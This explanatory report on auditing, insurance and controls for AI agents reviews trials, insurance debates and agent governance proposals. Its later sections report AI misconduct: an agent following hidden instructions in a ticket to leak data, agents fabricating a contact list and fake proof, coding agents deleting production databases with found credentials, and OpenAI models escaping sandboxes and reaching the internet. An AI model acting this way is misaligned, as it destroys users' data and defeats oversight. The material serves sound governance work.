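Health care does have a randomised trial, of a programme called SafeCare. SafeCare scores clinics and hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa against 170 standards, from governance to laboratory services, and certifies them at one of five levels. In *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 237 private and church-run facilities in Tanzania into two groups. One group got the full package, which included an improvement plan, mentoring, training and access to loans, while the other got only an initial assessment and a simple report.

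After at least 18 months, the facilities with the full package scored 4.4 points higher on SafeCare's 100-point scale. The researchers then checked the care itself in two ways, without the knowledge of the programme's staff. Fieldworkers watched 5,425 consultations and other contacts with patients. Staff took the right precaution against infection 57% of the time in the SafeCare group and 55% in the other, a difference that could be chance. Healthy fieldworkers also made 909 undercover visits, pretending to have conditions such as asthma or tuberculosis. Staff gave the correct treatment in 27% of these visits in the SafeCare group and 29% in the other.

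Some of the 4.4 points may not reflect better facilities, because the programme's assessors also did the mentoring and were therefore partly scoring their own work. The trial cannot show what the first assessment achieved, since both groups had one. Its result is consistent with earlier evidence, though. King and colleagues found three previous randomised trials of accreditation or similar schemes in poorer countries, which showed weak or no effects on clinical quality.

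### Checking the paperwork instead of the work

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, predicted this sort of outcome in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation then learns to produce whatever is easy to check. Sometimes staff fill in forms for the auditor but carry on as before, so the records no longer match the work. At other times they change the work to make the records look good. In both cases the audit reassures outsiders but gives them little information.

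For example, an auditor might see that the manager signed every large laptop order but never learn that the manager hadn't read any of them.

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan draw a related distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, meetings and audits. The safety of work is whether people get hurt. Rae and Provan argue that organisations can keep doing a great deal of safety work with little evidence that it makes work safer.

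The Tanzanian trial supports both arguments about as directly as a trial could, since the score went up but care did not improve. The second Gujarat experiment also supports them in a way, because a regulator that judged itself by inspections and citations would have considered the programme very successful even though it barely changed compliance.

The first Gujarat experiment fits this pattern less well. Auditors there were supposed to measure the pollution itself rather than check paperwork, but they still reported false numbers. They later became far more honest, although what they had to check had not changed. Their problem was a conflict of interest, which better-designed forms would not have solved.

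The workplace studies are evidence against the broad claim that auditing is mostly ritual. OSHA's inspectors walk through the building looking for hazards, and injuries seem to fall afterwards. The American certification results are stronger evidence against Power's view, because OHSAS 18001 requires the kind of documented system that Power distrusts. If the true effect is even half the 20% estimate, writing procedures down can help, perhaps because managers notice hazards while doing it. Audits can fail in the way Power describes, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually do.

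### Conditions for a useful audit

The Gujarat experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a lot, and that leaving this to the audited party works badly. Yet in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They don't suggest copying their scheme everywhere. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, for example, so an assignment might have to last several years. A large audit firm also has a reputation to protect, which should make it more honest, but the researchers think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without oversight.

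Changing who paid the auditors would probably not have worked on its own. The researchers could not test the parts of their reform separately, but they argue persuasively that the parts depend on each other. An unsupervised auditor can keep a higher fee without taking the measurements, and a randomly assigned auditor still cannot afford to take them if the fee is low.

Some evidence suggests that rechecking itself makes audits more accurate. When the colleges began to recheck plants under the old system, auditors with a recently rechecked client started to report more accurately at other plants under that system, apparently because they realised that someone might be checking. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, although that comparison was not randomised. Rechecks need not cover everything, since one reading in five was enough in Gujarat, but the person doing them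 must not profit from the same answer as the auditor. The undercover patients in Tanzania also served as a recheck, without which SafeCare's rising scores would have looked like better care.

All of this is easier when someone can measure the outcome. Pollution and injuries happen often enough to count, and OSHA audits a random sample of employers' injury reports to keep them honest. A company that fears one catastrophic failure in thirty years has nothing comparable to count. Its auditors have to examine controls instead of results, and are then most exposed to Power's problem. Planting faults, like the faulty orders a company can send through its own purchasing controls, is one way to get a measurable result sooner. (An AI agent poses a further difficulty, because it may have changed since the auditor tested it.)

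Organisations also have to face consequences for a bad result. Gujarat's worst polluters faced closure, and OSHA can fine an employer that breaks its rules. King and colleagues list weak financial and regulatory incentives among the possible reasons for SafeCare's failure. The size of the penalty probably matters less than whether it reaches the organisations that most need to change. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to better-chosen workplaces. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) adds that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, which makes a badly chosen visit a serious waste.

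A buyer that asks its supplier for an audit will usually get one that the supplier commissioned and nobody rechecked. The buyer can take its business elsewhere if the report is bad, but the supplier has little reason to fear this unless the buyer is a large customer. The buyer could do better by joining with the supplier's other customers to choose the auditor and pay for the audit. An insurer could also commission the audit, since it stands to lose money if the report is wrong.

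## Does insurance make the insured more careful?

An insurer's stake in accurate audits gives it a reason to make its clients safer, but insurance gives the clients themselves less reason to take care, because they gain less by preventing damage that someone else will pay for. This weaker incentive is called moral hazard. Which effect is larger depends on how the insurer sets its price and how much the client had to lose before it bought insurance.

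### A $30,000 safeguard

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of an accident for which it would owe other people $2 million. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year. A safeguard costing $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 2% and the expected loss to $40,000. If the company is uninsured and can afford to pay for the accident, it should buy the safeguard, because spending $30,000 reduces its expected loss by $60,000.

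Now suppose the company insures the whole loss at a flat premium, the same with or without the safeguard. Buying the safeguard would leave the company $30,000 poorer while the insurer kept the $60,000 saving, so a company that cares only about money will not buy it. If the insurer instead takes $60,000 off the premium of any client with the safeguard, the company comes out $30,000 ahead by buying it, so it will buy, as it would without insurance.

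An uninsured company with only $500,000 to lose would pay that amount after a $2 million accident and go bankrupt, and the victims would bear the other $1.5 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay money it does not have. The safeguard saves this company 3% of $500,000, or $15,000 a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the company doesn't buy it. In this example, any company with less than $1 million to lose will skip the safeguard.

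| The company's position | What the safeguard saves it each year | Does it pay $30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $2 million | $60,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, premium $60,000 lower with the safeguard | $60,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, $500,000 to lose | $15,000 | No |
| $500,000 to lose, but the law requires full cover at a risk-based premium | $60,000 | Yes |

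With a risk-based premium, the richer company is only as careful as it would have been without insurance, so the discount only restores the incentive that insurance took away. The poorer company is more careful than it was without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, generalises from cases like this, arguing that insurance can reduce harm only where something had already weakened the incentive to take care. Such causes include too little money, overconfidence about rare disasters, the hope of a government bailout, and safety research that a company pays for but its rivals can copy.

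Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would probably gain if governments made it compulsory. Other organisations funded the research, and Trout finished it before joining.

The poorer company would rarely buy $2 million of cover voluntarily, since most of the money would go to other people. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory, but it holds only if the law also makes the company liable for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warn that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

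A company's owners can have more to lose than its bank balance. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. If those are worth $600,000 to the owners of the $500,000 company, they have $1.1 million at stake, just enough to justify the safeguard. But a company that fears running out of cash more than an accident may cut its safety spending even further.

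Insurers face a second problem, adverse selection, because clients often know more about their own risk than the insurer does. If half the clients have the safeguard and the insurer can't tell which half, it must charge about $70,000 to break even. That is less than the careless clients' expected loss of $100,000 but more than the careful clients' $40,000, so some careful clients will leave. As they do, the premium will rise towards $100,000. The market may still survive, because many companies will pay extra to avoid a ruinous year. Compulsory insurance keeps careful clients in the market but doesn't reward them for being careful.

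### How insurers can encourage care

Underwriting is an insurer's assessment of a risk, by which it decides whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price. Insurers can encourage care at that stage or later:

- **Deductibles** leave the first part of each loss with the client. A $100,000 deductible would make the safeguard worth only $3,000 a year to the company in the example, and the deductible would have to exceed $1 million to justify the purchase by itself. Trout argues that even small deductibles can affect behaviour more than such sums imply.
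- **Risk-based prices** reward precautions. The discount for the safeguard needn't be the full $60,000, since anything above $30,000 would do.
- **Inspection** tells the insurer whether the client really has the safeguard and maintains it.
- **Conditions** go further than a discount. The insurer can refuse to cover a client without the safeguard, or refuse to pay if the client broke the terms of the policy.
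- **Safety research** finds better precautions. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can use these tools to regulate safety better than governments do. The two main reasons they give in the condensed version published by the Cato Institute are that insurers hold detailed information about accidents and that they lose money if they misjudge a risk, whereas a government agency does not. Insurers can also offer a choice where a regulator would impose a rule. If the safeguard would cost one unusual company $80,000 and prevent only $60,000 of harm, that company can pay the higher premium instead.

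Ben-Shahar and Logue add that an insurer can value benefits that its clients ignore. A hidden tracking device in one car discourages thieves from stealing other cars too, because they can't tell which cars have one. The owner gets little of that benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars gets more of it. Insurers have often taken 20% off the premium for such a device.

These are good reasons to think that insurers could make clients safer, but competition weakens their incentive to do so. Trout recounts an objection by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who doubt that insurers often act as regulators. If an insurer spends heavily to discover that the $30,000 safeguard works, a rival can offer the newly safe client a lower price because it didn't pay for the research. Insurers therefore spend too little on finding out what works, unless they cooperate or one of them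 has a monopoly. In support, Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance which found that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers act to maintain risk or even increase it. They reason that each insurer gains in the short term when its own clients become safer, but insurers as a group would have nothing to sell in a world without risk. This seems overstated for a competitive market, where an insurer that allowed its clients to suffer more losses for the industry's benefit would be the first to lose money.

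Liability insurers pay for successful lawsuits, which are only loosely related to harm, so they may prefer a good lawyer to a good safeguard if the lawyer costs less. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's study of insurance against discrimination claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did much less to promote healthy workplaces.

### Electricity, anaesthesia and nuclear power

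Supporters of regulation by insurance usually start with history. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include insurers and AIUC staff as well as academics. An insurer that funds safety research alone risks having rivals copy it. A shared laboratory partly solves this problem, since the insurers all pay for it and all use the results. It is hard to say how many fires the laboratory prevented, because wiring, building codes and firefighting were improving over the same decades.

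Anaesthesia is a similar case. The Closed Claims Project pooled files from finished malpractice claims so that doctors could look for patterns in accidents that each hospital saw only rarely. Trout and colleagues credit the resulting advice with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths, but monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the advice can't explain the whole fall. Insurers seem to have contributed mainly by supplying their files, and a regulator or a professional body could collect such data too.

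Nuclear power is the most detailed example. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and a 1957 law required them to carry it in exchange for a government backstop against the largest losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the main liability cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with the assessments of the government regulator and the industry's own safety body, so they probably reflect real differences in risk.

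The insurers' premiums also look well judged in retrospect. A 1981 study used them to calculate that the insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. When the regulator reviewed actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure was closer. Part of this may have been luck, since Trout notes that insurers charge extra whenever a risk is very uncertain, which would have raised the implied accident rate whether or not they understood reactors.

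Insurers' effect on safety is harder to establish than how well they set prices. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers much of the credit. One of these insurers, a mutual owned by its policyholders, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body. As an example of the institute's power, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how it once got a utility's chief executive fired by taking ignored warnings to the board and the regulator.

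But utilities created the safety body only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They had already carried compulsory insurance for two decades, and since 1975 the law had also made them share the cost of one another's largest accidents. Fear of another accident, and of how the government might respond, probably explains at least as much of the improvement as insurance does.

More careful studies of more ordinary risks have found mixed results. Trout cites one in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, though they were already safer than other drivers. Another, on oil and gas drilling, found that compulsory insurance improved environmental outcomes by making it harder for small firms to leave the damage to others. But research on American car insurance found strong evidence of moral hazard in traffic deaths. In studies of pollution insurance, cover seems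 to reduce rare, severe accidents such as oil spills, but its effect on frequent, minor pollution ranges from slightly helpful to harmful.

This pattern fits the safeguard example, because a firm can usually pay for minor pollution itself, while a huge spill would bankrupt it. But the evidence is thin. Trout relies mainly on theory and leaves a thorough review of the data to later research. The monitoring study compares two groups of insured drivers, so it can't show whether insurance made either group safer.

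### The cyber insurance record

Insurance against hacking is a closer precedent for insuring AI than insurance for anaesthesia or car crashes, because the technology changes quickly and insurers struggle to inspect their clients' systems. It began as cover for lawsuits over data breaches, after California in 2002 passed the first American law requiring companies to disclose breaches.

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, give discounts to clients that used them, and update the requirements every year, faster than any government could.

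Insurers mostly sent out questionnaires rather than carrying out detailed inspections. They asked whether a client encrypted its data, installed updates promptly and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A client can truthfully answer yes even if it encrypts its data badly or leaves some old accounts unprotected. Detailed inspections cost money, and in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) Schwarcz and Wolff add that many insurers avoided them for fear that annoyed clients would switch to competitors.

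Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most of them based the price on the client's revenue and industry. Under that pricing, a company that improves its security pays the same premium, as in the safeguard example. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly concludes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper means of verification.

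Insurers also found it hard to learn from their own claims. After an attack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want a written record of which safeguards were missing, because the client's opponents could use it in court. Without that record, the insurer lacks information it would need to price safeguards.

In 2019 and 2020, insurers received far more claims than they had predicted for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as proof of how little insurers knew about the risk. Insurance may also have encouraged some of the attacks. Trout lists ransomware and kidnap insurance as cases where cover can affect outsiders' behaviour, since criminals may expect more money from an insured victim.

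Trout judges the record more favourably, citing loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums). In 2017 two huge attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then returned to earlier levels. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on badly protected computers, and regards it as a failure to foresee pandemics.

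That explanation is incomplete, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, before the pandemic. The loss ratios show only that cyber insurers charge enough to stay in business, partly because they exclude the worst disasters and limit how much they will pay. An insurer can do that without its clients' security improving.

Insurers may have become better at this recently. Trout says they now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed on some protections to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

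These are improvements in what insurers ask for, and Trout gives no claims figures to show that clients have fewer losses as a result. Even if they did, the requirements might not be the cause, because companies that adopt one precaution probably take others too, as with certified workplaces. Comparing similar clients whose insurers imposed the same requirement at different times would be more informative. For now, the recent changes are a reason to doubt the bleakest account of cyber insurance, but they don't establish that it works.

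### Would insurance make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. Few laws require companies to report AI failures, so insurers will have little data, and what they have will soon be out of date. Most insurers also lack the expertise to assess an AI system. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, so insurers may require the wrong ones. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will base their prices on a client's size and sector, and will do more to help clients avoid lawsuits than to help them avoid accidents. They make an exception for harms that are easy to observe and count, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

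Trout accepts much of this but thinks that crudely priced insurance still helps, because premiums at least rise with how much a company does. Suppose the company with $500,000 to lose runs an AI service that earns $80,000 a year before accidents and causes $100,000 of expected harm. The company expects to pay only $25,000 of that harm, so it keeps the service running. If the law requires full insurance and the insurer ignores safeguards, the premium is about $100,000 and the company shuts the service down.

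Trout is right that a crude price can prevent harm, but here it does so by shutting down a service that a better price would have made safer. With the safeguard, the service would cost $30,000 to protect and cause $40,000 of expected harm, leaving a net benefit of $10,000. Schwarcz and Wolff are therefore right on the narrower point that such prices don't reward care.

Trout's other reply is that insurers can require a safeguard even when they can't price it. This would work in the example, because a company that can't get cover without the safeguard will buy it and keep the service running. But the insurer still has to know that the safeguard works and check that the client uses it, and cyber insurers found both difficult.

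Trout argues that AI should be easier to check than nuclear power was, because testers can attack an AI system cheaply and repeatedly to find its faults but cannot cause a reactor meltdown as a test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using the results of such tests to price insurance. This is promising because an insurer could test a new system without waiting years for claims. But it works only if the test results predict real losses, and cyber insurers never established that their questionnaires did.

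The strongest part of Trout's argument is about insurance that doesn't exist yet. Trout wants governments to require the few companies that build the most capable AI models to insure against specific catastrophes, such as a critical infrastructure failure or a biological weapons attack. Each company would need roughly $2 billion of cover or more, and the insurer could not exclude the named disasters. Companies could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive depends too much on the parent to restrain it.

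Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover on that scale. The developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government would have to make insurers create a joint pool, like the one they created for nuclear power. Either body would have so much money at stake in so few clients that it could afford to send in experts, and it would have no rivals to undercut it or copy its research. Cyber insurance had none of these features, so its failures are much stronger evidence of what happens when governments leave the market alone than they are against the plan. Trout agrees that the market won't produce such cover unaided.

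The plan has its own problems. Nuclear engineers inspect a modest number of plants that change slowly, whereas AI models can be replaced within months. Trout suggests that AI companies could lend their engineers to the mutual, since they employ most of the people with the right expertise. The mutual would then rely on its clients' staff to judge those clients, a milder version of the conflict of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors faced. Trout replies that no single company would control the mutual's board. That would stop one company from getting special treatment, but the members might still all agree that premiums were too high and inspections too strict.

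Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that governments set in advance, including compulsory testing, audits and reports of AI failures. They admit that regulators would have many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. Their case for compulsory reporting is more convincing, because both insurers and regulators need the data and companies have little reason to volunteer it. Congress did not pass a law requiring reports of serious cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the government's meeting about insurance. Trout also supports requiring companies to disclose more.

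The two sides disagree less about ordinary companies that use AI agents than about the companies that build the most capable models. Trout predicts that a broad requirement for developers and deployers to insure against many everyday harms, with lower limits and many exclusions, would do little if anything to reduce harm. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small clients and wait for claims. A company whose agent buys laptops would be one of those clients. Its insurer might pay for a bad order, depending on its terms for AI, but would probably know very little about the agent that placed it.

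## Which controls still work when the employee is an AI agent?

Suppose the company gives the purchasing clerk's job to an AI agent, which reads staff requests, compares suppliers and places orders through the same purchasing software. For now, we set the supplier aside and consider only what the company controls: the agent, its permissions, its logs and the people who supervise it. This is the easiest setting, so a control that fails here is unlikely to work between organisations.

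### The clerk's controls, one by one

| Control | Does it work on an agent? | What the company has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Yes | Cap total spending by all copies of the agent, as well as each order |
| Separated duties | Partly | Keep the permissions separate, but don't count a second copy of the same model as a second opinion |
| Manager's approval | At low volume | Send managers only as many orders as they have time to read |
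| Three-way match | Yes | Stop the agent from creating or editing the receiving document |
| Ledger | Yes | Record which copy acted, for whom, and what it had read |
| Colleagues who notice and report | Barely | Add automatic monitoring |
| Dismissal and prosecution | No | Name a person who answers for the agent |

The software that blocked the clerk's $15,000 order will block the agent's too. *Agent Risk Management*, a practitioner's essay, lists access control, transaction limits, rate limits and sandboxes (closed-off environments where software can do little damage) among the fixed controls that work on agents. It also warns that if rules settle every decision, the agent does no more than rule-based software would and costs more.

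The old gap in the spending limit gets wider, though. The clerk might have risked three orders of $5,000, but an agent could place 300 in a morning, or thirty copies could place ten each. The company therefore needs a daily cap on the combined spending of all copies.

Separating duties still stops one agent from completing a purchase alone, provided that ordering and payment need different logins. But a check by a second copy of the same model is much less independent than a check by a second person, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. An agent has no relatives to favour, but outsiders can manipulate it in ways that would not work on a clerk. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that opens a support ticket containing hidden instructions, follows them and discloses account data. Hidden instructions on a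 supplier's web page could similarly manipulate both a purchasing agent and a second copy checking its work.

Approvals can take up most of a manager's day. If the agents place 2,000 orders a day and 5% exceed the limit, a manager who spends four minutes on each of those 100 orders will need 6 hours and 40 minutes. Most managers would soon start approving orders without reading them.

An agent's software can log every step, which is more than any clerk writes down, but the log can contain false entries. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, which o3 had asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days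 searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The three-way match is less exposed to this kind of error, as long as a person still counts the delivered boxes.

The company can switch an agent off, but nobody should expect the threat of this to make it careful. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable person or body to answer for each agent's actions and for the limits on it. This gives the incentive to someone who can respond to it, though that person may be supervising far more activity than any clerk's manager did. The company also gains something, because it can correct a fault in every copy at once instead of retraining thirty clerks. (A bad update reaches every copy at once too.)

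### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but it was still technically able to alter live data. Software companies have long separated test systems from live ones to limit the damage a new programmer can do, but that control was missing here. Replit began separating the two automatically after the incident.

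PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a similar failure in April 2026. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports the account of its founder, Jer Crane. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credentials problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, the agent searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The live database and its backups were gone nine seconds later. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

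PocketOS nominally had several layers of protection. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands the user had not requested, but nothing enforced those instructions. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed data deletion. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the database, so one deletion removed both (a common-cause failure).

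The most important missing control was a narrow permission, because a token that could only manage web addresses would have been enough to prevent the deletion. Crane also complained that Railway did not ask for confirmation, such as typing the word DELETE. The agent could have typed the word itself, so the confirmation has to come from someone other than the agent.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This "confession" attracted a lot of attention but is poor evidence of what went wrong. A model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything afterwards, and Reid and colleagues note that even the reasoning a model writes before acting may not match what it then does. The record of commands sent to Railway is more reliable evidence.

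### Who did it, and who allowed it?

Reid and colleagues examine four management practices that agents strain: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. All four get harder when a company divides one job among several agents.

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. Suppose one agent collects requests, another chooses the supplier, a third places the order, and 50 unsuitable laptops arrive. The logs may have gaps, or they may be complete but so long that nobody can find the decisive step. Better record-keeping helps with both problems, but it cannot help if every agent acted reasonably and the error came from how their actions combined. The company should therefore decide who is accountable for the process before anything goes wrong.

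It also has to connect each agent to a person. That fails when several agents share a login, or when one agent serves a whole office and nobody records whose request it was handling. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy its own identity, tied to a named owner, and say that mature technical standards for this already exist.

Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts within a mandate from its principal. If a clerk who cannot approve payments asks a colleague to approve one, the colleague will probably ask why. An agent in the colleague's place may simply comply, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. An agent that lacks a permission can then act through another agent that has it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to check authority again at every sensitive action,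 and to give an agent that takes over part of a task narrower permissions than the agent that delegated it.

Agents can also start other agents, which may keep running after the company shuts down the first one. A shutdown therefore has to reach these other agents too, and each of them should expire after a set time in case the shutdown signal fails. If the company withdraws a permission, the change must interrupt work already under way.

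### What gets lost in a handoff

Many failures occur when an agent stays within its authority but leaves something out of a message. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks the company's chatbot for a two-night trip to Sydney next week, with a hotel near a conference. The chatbot looks up the dates and the venue, then passes the job to a booking agent in an ordinary sentence that repeats the request accurately but doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the contractor, like most travelling employees, is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

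Reid and colleagues propose a structured handoff, in which one agent passes information to another in a fixed form that software can check. Here, the form has separate fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. Two of them are empty, so the booking agent stops and sends the chatbot back to the contractor. The form is also a convenient place to log what passed between the agents.

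A form catches missing information much better than wrong information. If the chatbot had entered a guess for the airport, every field would have been full and the booking would have gone through. The company could reduce this risk by making the chatbot record where each answer came from.

Structured handoffs might prevent some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found in systems of several agents. According to Reid and colleagues' summary of the findings, roughly one failure in three came from poor coordination between agents. Some agents withheld information or failed to ask for clarification, which a good handoff form should partly prevent. Others drifted away from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning, which a form would do little about. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the proportions may have changed.

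Sometimes it is better to avoid handoffs between agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider first whether a fixed sequence of steps, some of them done by a language model, would be enough. It probably would be for a company that buys the same laptop every month.

### Supervising and testing something that fast

Oversight means that responsible people can see what agents are doing, understand it and intervene. The manager with 100 approvals a day has formal oversight but little real control. Reid and colleagues describe how such reviewers come to trust the system too much, get tired, and eventually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through.

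They suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. Fixed rules can handle small, reversible orders, so that people review only the large, unusual or irreversible ones. The company can also test its reviewers with planted errors, and reserve some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. Managers will probably find slowing the agents the hardest of these measures to accept, because speed was the reason for buying them.

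Requiring more approvals can make oversight worse. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that sending every action to a person for approval would technically meet that requirement but defeat its purpose.

Evaluation means checking whether a system is fit for its job, before the company starts using it and for as long as it runs. Testing each agent separately is not enough, because some failures appear only after several agents have worked together for a while. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in a closed environment and deliberately causing faults, for instance by delaying a reply or corrupting a message. Testers have to repeat each run, because the same starting point can lead to different results.

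Even a well-resourced developer's tests can miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

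Risk managers normally approve a new system by listing everything it might do. That is impossible for an agent with a broad job, so they either refuse it or allow only a narrow version. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating the agent like an apprentice instead, and extending its authority as evidence of good work accumulates. This is reasonable while the agent stays the same, but if the company replaces the underlying model, much of the evidence will be about the old one.

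### Rules that take earlier steps into account

An ordinary permission covers one type of action. The purchasing agent may need to read suppliers' bank details and send emails, so the company allows both. If the agent reads the bank details and emails them to a stranger, it has used only permissions it was supposed to have.

Kaptein and colleagues propose software outside the agent that checks each action before it happens. Each rule uses the agent's identity, its actions so far in the task, its proposed next action, and a shared record of what the company's other agents have done. The rule then produces a score from 0 to 1, intended as the probability that the action would be a violation.

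One rule is meant to prevent data leaks. Suppose the company rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 10. When an agent tries to send anything outside the company, the software scores the attempt by taking the highest rating of any data the agent has used in the task and dividing it by 10. If the agent has read only a public price list, rated 1, its email scores 0.1 and is sent. If it has also read bank details, rated 8, the same email scores 0.8, and the software might pause the task until a person approves. The rule will cause some false alarms because it ignores whether the email contains any bank details.

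The software combines the scores *p* from all its rules into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can add up and block an action that no single rule would have blocked. Ten scores of 0.1, for example, combine to about 0.65. The formula also assumes that violations of different rules are independent. If one fact, such as an unfamiliar email address, raises all ten scores, the combined score overstates the danger.

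Rules like these could also close the gap in the spending limit. The company could block any order that would take the week's spending with one supplier above $5,000, and the shared record would let the software count orders from every copy of the agent.

The proposal is sensible but untested. The paper contains no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops software of this kind. Kyvvu's scores measure how serious a concern is, because there isn't yet enough data to convert them into probabilities. The checks also work only if every action passes through them, and an agent that can write and run its own code may be able to bypass them. If the checking software fails, the company using the agents has to stop them or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping them wherever regulators require the controls.

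They also assume that agents do not plan ways around the rules. In March 2026 they considered this assumption reasonable for agents at the time, but fragile. It looked more fragile by September, when a model in training at OpenAI used a faulty network setting to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off.

### How OpenAI contains its own models

OpenAI's monitoring system flagged that incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

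A more serious incident had happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this incident that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models, and sets out a system with several layers of controls.

At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company now also uses safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring and allows no live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach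 internal code and messages, so the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on live monitoring.

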